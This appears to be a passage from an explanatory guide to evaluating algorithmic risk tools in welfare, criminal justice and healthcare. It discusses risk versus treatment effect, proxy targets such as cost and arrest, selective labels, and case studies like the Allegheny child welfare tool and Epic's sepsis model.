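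A US programme for unemployed people is closer to that situation. It scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required those with the highest scores to use employment and training services. When a local office had too few places for everyone at its cut-off score, it chose among them at random. Offices had different cut-offs, so researchers could compare the effect of the services at different levels of risk. Liu and colleagues report that the resulting 2003 study, by Black and others, found that claimants at moderate risk benefited most. The model predicted time on benefits better than other states' models did, but its predictions were a poor guide to who would gain from the services.

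In *Mind the Gap*, Liu and colleagues, drawing on Zhou (2023), analysed data on supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Supervised release there means electronic monitoring. For a time, the county used a grid that recommended monitoring for defendants whose Public Safety Assessment scores were above certain thresholds. The researchers estimated how much monitoring reduced missed court dates, dividing defendants by race and predicted risk of missing court.

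Monitoring tended to reduce missed court dates somewhat more among riskier defendants, so risk was a reasonable guide to monitoring's effect within each racial group. It was a worse guide across groups, because the estimated effects were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. A single risk threshold can therefore assign monitoring to someone it would help little and not to someone it would help more.

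This evidence is weaker than the student experiment. Judges decided who wore a monitor, and they may have had reasons the records don't contain, such as a defendant's manner in court. Liu and colleagues also assumed that judges followed every recommendation, although judges have wide discretion. The researchers say their analysis isn't enough to support precise policy advice. But they argue that anyone who thinks higher-risk defendants deserve more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds, instead of assuming that the extra scrutiny is also efficient.

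Zhou's own analysis accounts for the judge's role, because a recommendation makes no difference if the judge ignores it or would have ordered monitoring anyway. Zhou estimates separately how recommendations change judges' decisions and how monitoring changes defendants' behavior. On these estimates, small changes to a simple scorecard could more than halve the disparities in supervision with comparatively little loss of benefit. The calculation assumes that judges would respond to the new recommendations as they did to the old ones, which is more plausible for a small change than for a large one.

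### Studying interventions instead of predictions

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that criminal justice should use machine learning to suggest possible causes of crime, which researchers could then test, instead of using it to forecast who will offend. In their view, a high risk score can give a judge reason not to release someone but gives little idea of what would lower the risk.

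They note that courts did not always treat risk assessment as forecasting. In the 1920s, clinicians used early versions to look for ways to rehabilitate offenders. In the 1970s, statistical tools replaced these versions and relied on fixed facts such as age and criminal history, which predict reoffending well but which no programme can change. Later tools added "needs" such as unemployment and drug use so that officials could choose treatments, but developers still selected these factors by how well they predicted reoffending.

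Barabas and colleagues use an example from other researchers to show why that can mislead. Suppose heavy policing in a neighbourhood leads to more arrests and also makes residents resent the police. Resentment will then predict re-arrest, and a tool might list it as a need. A course that made people less resentful would not reduce arrests, because the heavy policing would continue. The tool could therefore forecast re-arrest accurately but still point to an intervention that would not prevent it.

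They want courts to test programmes in randomised trials where possible, and otherwise by comparing similar people who were treated differently. They cite a Florida study that matched defendants in this way and found that electronic monitoring reduced new crime in every demographic group, but that the reduction was smallest among violent offenders. A court that monitored only the defendants it considered most dangerous could therefore be using monitors on the group they affect least.

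Such research is uncommon. In one large survey that Barabas and colleagues cite, only 16% of evaluations of US criminal justice interventions used randomised experiments. Corrections departments are short of money, and some critics object to withholding a programme from vulnerable people to create a control group. Barabas and colleagues answer that medicine faces the same problem and has rules for handling it, and that nobody would now introduce a drug without trials. The comparison is fair for programmes whose benefits are uncertain, but harder to apply to jail, since few people would accept a court choosing at random whom to lock up.

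Their proposal also leaves the judge to decide today whether a defendant can safely go home. Knowing that a programme works on average doesn't answer that question, but a forecast can help. Barabas and colleagues are right, though, that even jail is less like an umbrella than it looks. Although it ensures that a defendant is available for trial, they cite research finding that high bail, which often keeps people in jail, increases reoffending in the long run.

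### Reasons to choose by risk

Effects are much harder to estimate than risks. An agency can check a risk forecast by waiting to see what happens, but it can never check a treatment's effect on one person, because it sees that person's outcome either with the help or without it, never both. Researchers have to compare groups of people who did and didn't get help. Without an experiment, they must assume that the records include everything that influenced both who got help and how things turned out. They also need people of every kind in both groups, and one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome.

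Even a good experiment may be too small to show who benefits most. The New York study was designed to measure the average effect of reminders, and even with 25,167 students its estimates of who benefited most were noisy. The most successful rule in the table used an ordinary forecast of each student's chance of filing instead of the causal forest, and assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If that amount is 1.3, a student with a 50% chance of filing rises to 56.5%, one with a 5% chance rises to 6.4%, and one with a 95% chance rises to 96.1%. The rule therefore favours students in the middle. It needed both an accurate forecast and an experiment, so the two approaches can work together.

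Wang and colleagues acknowledge that causal methods need extra data or extra assumptions, and that a lender might wait years to learn whether a different kind of loan reduced defaults. Results from one place may not hold in another. An agency that can't run a full trial can still do what the unemployment offices did. When there are more people at the cut-off than places, it can choose among them by lottery and compare the results. This tests the programme only on people near the cut-off, but they are the people whom moving it would affect first.

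There are also reasonable aims other than preventing the most harm. Many people think that those in the worst position have the strongest claim to help, even if they benefit less from it. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to prioritize people by baseline risk. They quote guidance for courts recommending that limited community resources "should go to people with the highest need". They describe the same conflict in helping the unemployed, between those who will be out of work longest and those whom the services would get back to work soonest.

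An agency that takes this view should know that, in the example with 100 places, ten more people suffer the bad outcome if it helps group A instead of group B. To prefer group A, it has to think that preventing one bad outcome there is worth at least as much as preventing three in group B. Some agencies might accept that for homelessness, if the people in group A also had the worst health and nobody else to turn to. The argument from need doesn't apply to burdens such as ankle monitors and investigations. A high risk may be a reason to impose a burden, but only if the burden is likely to prevent enough harm to justify its effect on the person.

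## Check that the predicted outcome stands for the real goal

Even when a forecast would be enough to make the decision, the model may be predicting the wrong thing. The target it predicts, such as removal from home, may poorly match the construct it is meant to stand for, such as harm to a child. An evaluator has to find out how much the two differ and whom the difference affects.

### The oracle question

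Coston and colleagues suggest that an agency decide what it would ask an oracle who could answer any question about the future. Their sample question for a child abuse hotline is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency then lists the outcomes it has on record and asks how each differs from the oracle's answer, and for which people the difference is likely to be largest.

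One outcome the tool could predict is another call to the hotline about the same child. The county knows this outcome for every child, whether or not anyone investigated the first report. But calls are an imperfect measure of harm, because people sometimes call when nothing is wrong and some suffering is never reported. Coston and colleagues add that families of colour and poor families are more likely to be reported again, whatever the true risk. Removal from home is closer to serious harm, but it happens only if an investigator and a court act. Allegheny County's target also covers two years, while the sample question covers one.

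Until November 2018, Version 1 of Allegheny County's tool used one model to predict removal and another to predict repeat calls about children whose first report the screener had dismissed. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped the repeat-call model from Version 2. They explain that a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which people kept calling about the same issue, and that calls to the hotline are the most racially disproportionate step in the process. Screeners also found that the calls this model scored highly seemed less worth investigating. When the developers compared both models' scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-call scores added nothing to the removal scores.

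### Five tests from measurement theory

Psychologists have the same problem with depression and intelligence, which they can't observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Coston and colleagues apply several parts of this idea to predictive tools.

| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to removal from home |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the target look like a measure of the construct? | Removal looks more like a sign of harm than a repeat call does |
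| Content | Do experts think it is a good measure of the construct? | A paediatrician might point out harms that rarely lead to removal |
| Convergent | Does it agree with another measure of the same construct, taken at the same time? | Compare removals with an independent assessment of the children |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from related things it should not measure? | Check that removal is not mainly a sign of poverty |
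| Predictive | Does it forecast a related event later on? | Check whether children with high scores later go to hospital with injuries |

Some of these tests are easier to pass than others. A target that lacks face validity is probably a bad one, but many bad targets look reasonable. Convergent validity can mislead if the second measure has the same flaws as the first. For instance, removals and confirmed allegations of abuse would probably agree fairly well, but both depend on the same agency's investigations.

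### When some harm is easier to record

Suppose two districts have 1,000 children each, and 10% of the children in each come to harm. Officials record 30% of these cases in the first district and 60% in the second.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Children harmed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmed children in the records | 30 | 60 |
| Average risk according to a perfect model of the records | 3% | 6% |
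| Harmed children missing from the records | 70 | 40 |

The model rates the second district twice as risky, just as a perfect forecast of re-arrest makes a neighbourhood look riskier if police there catch more of its offenders. If nobody records harm that didn't happen, the relationship is

P(recorded harm) = P(harm) × P(recorded | harm)

The last term distorts the ranking only when it varies between districts. If officials recorded 30% of the harm in both districts, the model would understate everyone's risk by the same proportion but still rank the districts correctly. When the recording rates differ, the agency needs to know each one to correct the scores, and it can't learn them from the records alone.

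Police records have gaps this large. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both listed by police as Black or white. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. A tool trained on re-arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to understate the risk of reoffending for the kinds of defendants more common in Memphis.

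Many researchers prefer to test tools on re-arrest for violent crime because they consider it less biased than re-arrest for any crime. Police have more discretion over drug and traffic offences, and there is ample evidence that members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for them. In the violent incidents, though, police made arrests more often when the offender was white (56%) than when the offender was Black (42%). Much of this gap came from differences between places. In both Memphis and Nashville, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but 89% of offenders in Memphis were Black, compared with 57% in Nashville.

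Arrest rates also depend on the crime. Police made an arrest in about 70% of murders but only about a quarter of rapes. Two defendants could be equally likely to commit another violent crime, but the one more likely to commit rape would have a lower risk of re-arrest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a tool should either account for these differences or predict only the crime of concern.

These data are not enough to work out a correction. The records don't identify offenders, so nobody can follow one person's crimes and arrests over time. They also leave out crimes that police never hear about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations. Some of the differences between cities may come from how police departments record incidents. But the size and inconsistency of the gaps make it hard to treat re-arrest for violence as a neutral measure of violence, and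 a single adjustment for race would not solve this problem.

### Cost in place of need

A faulty target can sometimes be fixed. The best evidence comes from a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for "care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments for people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the tool's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get.

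The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

The tool's scores corresponded to nearly the same costs for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

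The disparity arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, along with distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this spending gap, a more accurate cost forecast would not have removed the disparity in health.

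To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, information no model could have in advance.

For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

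| Target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model that predicted illness was better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding expensive ones. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

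The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same predictors and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

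Changing one part of the model greatly improved its predictions, but the researchers did not measure whether patients became healthier. They also note that health systems assume the neediest patients benefit most from care management. The same assumption about risk and benefit failed for reminders to New York students. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

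The repair was possible because the hospital already had a better measure of need for the same patients. An agency with a doubtful target should therefore look for an outcome closer to its goal before it gives up on prediction or adjusts the model for fairness. Courts are less likely to find such a repair because they have no comparable record of crimes that led to no arrest.

### Goals with several parts

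The new health index combined two aims, and many decisions have more than one. In Coston and colleagues' example, a hotline may want to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A model trained to predict only one of these can do well in testing but badly on the two together. Economists call this "omitted payoff bias".

Suppose child A has a 20% risk of immediate danger and a 10% risk of long-term neglect, while child B has a 5% risk of danger and a 50% risk of neglect. A model trained only on danger ranks A first. If the agency considers danger twice as bad as neglect, B should come first, with 2 × 5 + 50 = 60 points to A's 2 × 20 + 10 = 50. If it considers danger three times as bad, A should come first, with 70 points to B's 65. More data would improve the four risk estimates, but the agency would still have to decide how much worse danger is than neglect.

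An agency may give outcomes relative weights without openly choosing them. Version 1 of the Allegheny tool showed screeners the highest score that either of its models gave any child. In the developers' example, one child scored 12 for removal and 15 for repeat calls, and a younger sibling scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. Under this rule, a 15 for repeat calls counted as much as a 15 for removal, although a child's removal to foster care is far more serious than another phone call.

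### Checking the Allegheny score against hospital injuries

The developers of the Allegheny tool accepted that it might be predicting how the child protection system responds instead of what happens to children. To check, they linked the county's reports to records from the children's hospital that most local children use. They compared children whom Version 2's high-risk rule would flag with children it would not, and used cancer as a placebo because abuse and neglect should not cause it.

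The table gives odds ratios for hospital visits after a report. An odds ratio of 1.73 means the odds of a visit were 73% higher for flagged children.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are evidence for the tool. The developers trained the model on removals, but it also picked out children who were more likely to be injured, according to a hospital that doesn't decide who goes into care. A later analysis found a stronger relationship by comparing children at the extremes. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Study in JAMA Pediatrics confirms the value of predictive risk modelling* (2020), an announcement from the developers' own research centre, reports that children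 with high scores were nine times as likely as those with low scores to have a hospital visit for an abusive injury. The announcement describes this as "settling a longstanding debate" about removal as a proxy for harm.

That goes too far. Most of the reports left to screeners' discretion concern neglect, and injuries are a poor sign of whether a child is hungry or left alone. Abusive injuries are also rare in hospital records. In the 2020 analysis, only about 2 in 100 of the highest-scoring children had a hospital visit for such an injury, so the check provides little information about most of the families the tool flags.

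The placebo test for Version 2 also had a worrying result. Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the one for abusive injury. For all children together, the cancer result was compatible with chance. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong relationship with cancer and took this as a sign that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries. Cancer is rare, so the result for children who were not Black may be a fluke, and the 2020 analysis found no association. But it could also mean that flagged families use the hospital more for other reasons, which would account for some of the relationship with injuries too.

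A diagnosis of abuse also depends on a doctor's suspicion. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* reports that Black children had 10% higher odds of suspected abuse after researchers adjusted for social and economic factors and hospital type. MDedge names the lead researcher as Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford. The difference might reflect biased suspicion, real differences in abuse or both, but it makes the hospital's abuse codes a less independent check than they seem. The figures for all injuries depend less on such judgements.

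The tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics interpret the racial difference in the table as a sign that the tool is particularly sensitive to the risk facing white children, who may therefore be getting too little protection. A critic could reply that a high score is weaker evidence of danger for a Black child than for a white child. The odds ratios don't show which interpretation is right, because they compare flagged children with unflagged children of the same group and don't measure how often flagged children in each group were injured.

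### Testing what a score should not predict

Amanda Coston, who led the earlier work on validity, has since turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. The test, presented in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026), checks whether a score predicts acceptable outcomes better than an "impermissible" one, such as race. If race is correlated with the real goal, the score may unavoidably predict race to some extent, so the test compares how well it predicts each outcome instead of requiring it to contain no information about race.

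1. The evaluator chooses one or more acceptable outcomes and an impermissible one.
2. Using data set aside for the purpose, the evaluator converts the score into a separate, calibrated probability for each outcome.
3. For each person in a further set of data, the evaluator measures how far each probability was from what happened.
4. A significance test checks whether the errors are larger for the impermissible outcome. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the evaluator ranks each person's errors and compares the average rank with what random shuffling would produce.

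A score passes if the evidence is strong enough to reject the possibility that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the intended one. A failed test is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether US law students would get above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of students. It failed for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91% of them. A version trained to hide race from its predictions also failed. Both versions would have passed without the calibration in the second step.

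The failure for race is less informative than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data were white. Coston's main analysis measures error by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Guessing a 93% chance of being white for everyone gives an average log loss of about 0.25, while guessing 50% for above-median grades gives 0.69. A model could therefore predict grades fairly well, contain no information about race and still fail. Calibration doesn't remove this difference. The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern about the original model is justified.

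Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, on data from Broward County, Florida. The acceptable outcome was re-arrest within two years, which Coston used only for illustration and with strong reservations. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed both tests, though it failed the race test narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cut-off of 0.025. The AUCs were 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Under-25s were a minority of defendants, so the problem with base rates may have affected the age result.

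A child welfare agency could use the test to check whether its score mainly identifies families who have a lot of contact with public services. It could treat removal and later injuries as the acceptable outcomes and heavy use of services as the impermissible one. The agency should report the AUCs alongside the test, especially if one outcome is much rarer than another. Even a clear pass would not show that removal is a good measure of harm, because a score can predict removal much better than it predicts service use and still miss children whose suffering never reaches a court.

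## Check whom the records cover and how past decisions shaped them

An agency can choose a good prediction target and still get the risks wrong, because past decisions shaped its records. Decisions by judges, lenders or screeners determined whose outcomes could be observed, and may have changed those outcomes as well. An evaluator can check the records for three faults before anyone trains a model.

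| Fault | What goes wrong | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | The agency knows the outcome only for people who got a certain decision, such as defendants a judge released | Count the people with no recorded outcome and ask whose decision hid it |
| Treated outcomes | Past help lowered the recorded risk of those who received it | Look for groups that seem safe but received a lot of help |
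| Changed population | The tool moves to a place or time with different people or base rates | Compare recent local outcomes with the training data |

### Outcomes that nobody saw

The developers of Version 2 of the Allegheny tool trained it only on investigated reports, because a court rarely removes a child whose family no investigator has visited. But screeners now see a score for every report, including the kinds they used to dismiss. The AUC of 0.76 applies only to investigated children, and the AUC for all reported children could be higher or lower.

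Missing outcomes can also hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues describe research on consumer loans in which a model's performance gaps between demographic groups looked much smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. In data on police stops in New York City, error rates could be equal among stopped residents but unequal among all residents. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise finds that a disparity measured only among accepted people is a flawed guide for training a fair model.

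The problem is worst when the decision maker knows something the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge talks to them in court, jails the 50 who seem unreliable and releases the other 50. Five of those released (10%) miss their court dates. If 40% of the jailed defendants would have missed theirs, the true risk for the whole group is 25%, but a model trained only on the released defendants will estimate it at 10%. The model would recommend releasing all 100, and 25 of them would miss their court dates.

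Collecting more data may not help once the model's decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one kind of person, and everyone it accepts has a good outcome. Retraining on those people pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no failures that would lower it.

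### Outcomes that help had already changed

Suppose a county has two groups of 100 families. In group A, 40% of children would come to harm if the county did nothing, but investigators have always visited these families and arranged help, so the records show harm in only 10%. The county has left group B alone, and the records show harm in 20%.

| | Harm in group A | Harm in group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
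| Investigators visit group A, as in the records | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Investigators visit group B, as the model suggests | 40 | 10 | 50 |

A model trained on these records rates group B as twice as risky as group A, so the investigators move to group B. Even if their help halves the risk there, total harm rises from 30 cases to 50, because group A loses the help that kept its risk down.

The model would pass an ordinary test with perfect calibration, because the records held back from training also show 10% for group A and 20% for group B. In the notation for risk and treatment effects, the model has learned E[Y(1)|X] for group A and E[Y(0)|X] for group B, and the county has compared them as if they were the same quantity. Retraining wouldn't fix this. The new records would show 40% in group A and 10% in group B, so the county would send the investigators back to group A, then move them again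 after the next retraining.

In a well-known real case, a hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk than other pneumonia patients. Wang and colleagues explain that doctors were more likely to put patients with asthma in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have taken intensive care away from patients whose risk was lower because they received it.

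Wang and colleagues expect the same difficulty in most real applications. If a problem is important enough for someone to build a model, they argue, an institution is probably already doing something about it. The Allegheny developers avoided the crudest form of this difficulty by leaving out uninvestigated families, but their records still include the effects of what happened after the investigation. If a caseworker found support that allowed a family to keep a child at home, that child is recorded as not removed, and the model learns to rate similar children as lower risk.

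### A tool that moves to a new place

Wang and colleagues give two examples from criminal justice. Researchers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System on a small sample of defendants in Ohio, and courts across the United States now use it. The Public Safety Assessment draws on a much broader set of 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Yet in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data.

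Suppose that 10% of defendants in the tool's high-risk group commit a violent offence in the training data, and that everyone's risk is a tenth as high in a new county. Defendants labelled "high risk" there have a 1% chance of committing a violent offence, so if the tool flags 200 of them, about two will do so, instead of the 20 expected from the training data. The tool's AUC can stay the same despite this change.

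Wang and colleagues conclude that courts detain too many people as a result. Whether they do depends on how judges use the scores, which only field trials can show. The fault in the scores is easier to fix, because a county can set its own thresholds using local outcomes. But it will have those outcomes only for defendants its judges released, so it may first need to address this gap, known as the selective labels problem.

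### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in the late 2010s that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 patients at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. By these figures, only about one in eight of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

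Part of the gap came from the patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and wasn't the one that matters to patients. A hospital that sees a vendor's accuracy figure therefore needs to know what the vendor counted as a case and whose patients it used.

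Later tests of the first version had results mostly similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it. The second version beat the first at every site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version untuned on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

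| Version and test | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| First, Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| First, Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | About 12% |
| First, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Second, four health systems, tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Second, Boston, untuned, one score per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Second, Boston, untuned, repeated scores | 0.62 | 4% |

The last two rows describe the same patients. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Most tests judge each stay by its highest score, but for patients who developed sepsis, the Boston test counted only scores from the eight hours before sepsis began. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's accuracy, because it discards earlier false alarms for those patients. They also checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, which is closer to what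 a nurse experiences. By that measure, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. When they simulated a common remedy, silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

Wong and colleagues also found a lower AUC when they judged individual scores, but still 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference from Boston, but the hospitals and methods also differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a threshold that works in one hospital could work badly in another.

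Past decisions also shape these results. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so untreated cases don't appear in the data. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, and the false alarm could then look correct in the patient's record. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. The Boston hospitals prevented alerts from influencing doctors' orders by running the model without showing staff the scores. Any hospital can do this before it switches on the alerts.

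Wang and colleagues write that Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all model after the criticism. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version and more than 100 organisations still using the first. The second version clearly predicts better, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether either version saves lives.

### Remedies and what they assume

A counterfactual risk model predicts what would happen under one decision, such as leaving a family alone. In the simplest version, developers train it on families the county left alone and then apply it to everyone. As with estimates of treatment effects, the records must contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues note that some of this information can be missing when the tool is in use, as long as the developers had it for training.

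The method also needs overlap, meaning that some people of every kind must have received the decision in question. The county with two groups of families never left a family in group A alone, so no calculation on its records can recover the 40%. If it had left ten of those families alone for reasons unrelated to their risk, it would expect harm in about four.

Reweighting deals with a changed population by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are more common in the new place. Each person in the old data gets the weight

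w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

where x is what the agency knows about the person. Suppose 80% of the training cases are urban and 20% rural, and the model is wrong about 10% of the urban cases and 30% of the rural ones. Its overall error rate is 14%. In a county where half the cases are rural, each urban case gets a weight of 0.625 and each rural case 2.5, and the expected error rate rises to 20%. The calculation assumes that people with the same records have the same risk in both places. It would not rescue the Public Safety Assessment in a county where violent reoffending is rarer even among people with identical records.

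*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) offers a way to test a model before use when the population has changed and some outcomes are missing. The researchers warn that selective labels can make the relationship between people's records and their outcomes appear to have changed when it hasn't. An agency that sees such a change should check whose outcomes are missing before attributing it to the new population.

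When important information is missing from the records, an agency can calculate a range instead of a single figure. Of the 100 defendants who looked identical on paper, five of the 50 released missed court. Without any assumption about the 50 who were jailed, the risk for the whole group lies between 5% and 55%. If the court assumes that the jailed defendants were at least as risky as those released but no more than three times as risky, the range narrows to between 10% and 20%. But a wrong assumption can produce a range that excludes the true figure, which was 25% in this example because the jailed defendants were four times as risky.

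*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same trade-off explicit. If judges may have had information missing from the records, the paper's method gives only partial answers about whether an algorithm could improve on their decisions, and only for certain measures of error. Exact answers require overlap and the assumption that, among people with the same records, release was unrelated to the outcome.

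When past decisions leave some outcomes unknown, experts can sometimes estimate them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome. The researchers use standard tests for patients whose outcome is certain and ask experts to judge what would have happened to the rest. They call these judgements imperfect, and an expert may share the beliefs that led to the original treatment, but using the judgements is better than leaving those patients out of the test.

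### Comparing lenient judges with strict ones

Differences between judges can also help fill in missing outcomes, because some judges release far more defendants than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge will release some of the sort of people a strict judge would have jailed, and researchers can see what those people do after release.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec, Ludwig and Mullainathan used this idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, their 2018 study of bail in New York City. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and judges had released about three-quarters of them. They trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would miss court, using the current charge, criminal history and age, but not race. They focused on missed court dates because New York law required judges to consider only that risk,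 and in much of the paper they used "crime" as shorthand for missing court.

In the main simulation, the algorithm jailed defendants in order of predicted risk. When it jailed as many people as the judges had, crime in this sense fell by up to 24.7%. It could instead jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

To get these figures, the researchers had to guess the risk of the defendants whom judges had jailed. They gave each one the risk of released defendants with similar records. The same step turned 25% into 10% for the 100 defendants who looked identical on paper, so the researchers needed a check that didn't depend on it.

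Their check, called contraction, uses only people whose outcomes are known, so nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and treat the ten with the highest predicted risk as if they had been jailed. If seven of those ten missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm would then have released as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer missed court dates.

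In the real data, the algorithm also chose better than the stricter judges. This is good evidence that those judges were jailing some fairly safe defendants while releasing riskier ones. This conclusion depends on cases being assigned to judges at random, and on judges affecting whether defendants miss court only by releasing or jailing them.

The check doesn't fully confirm the two headline figures. Contraction can only simulate jailing more people than the lenient judges did, and those judges have already jailed the defendants who worried them most, so it tests an algorithm that adds to a lenient judge's choices rather than one that replaces them. The estimate that the city could jail 41.9% fewer people involves releasing some defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. When the researchers repeated the simulation assuming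 that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

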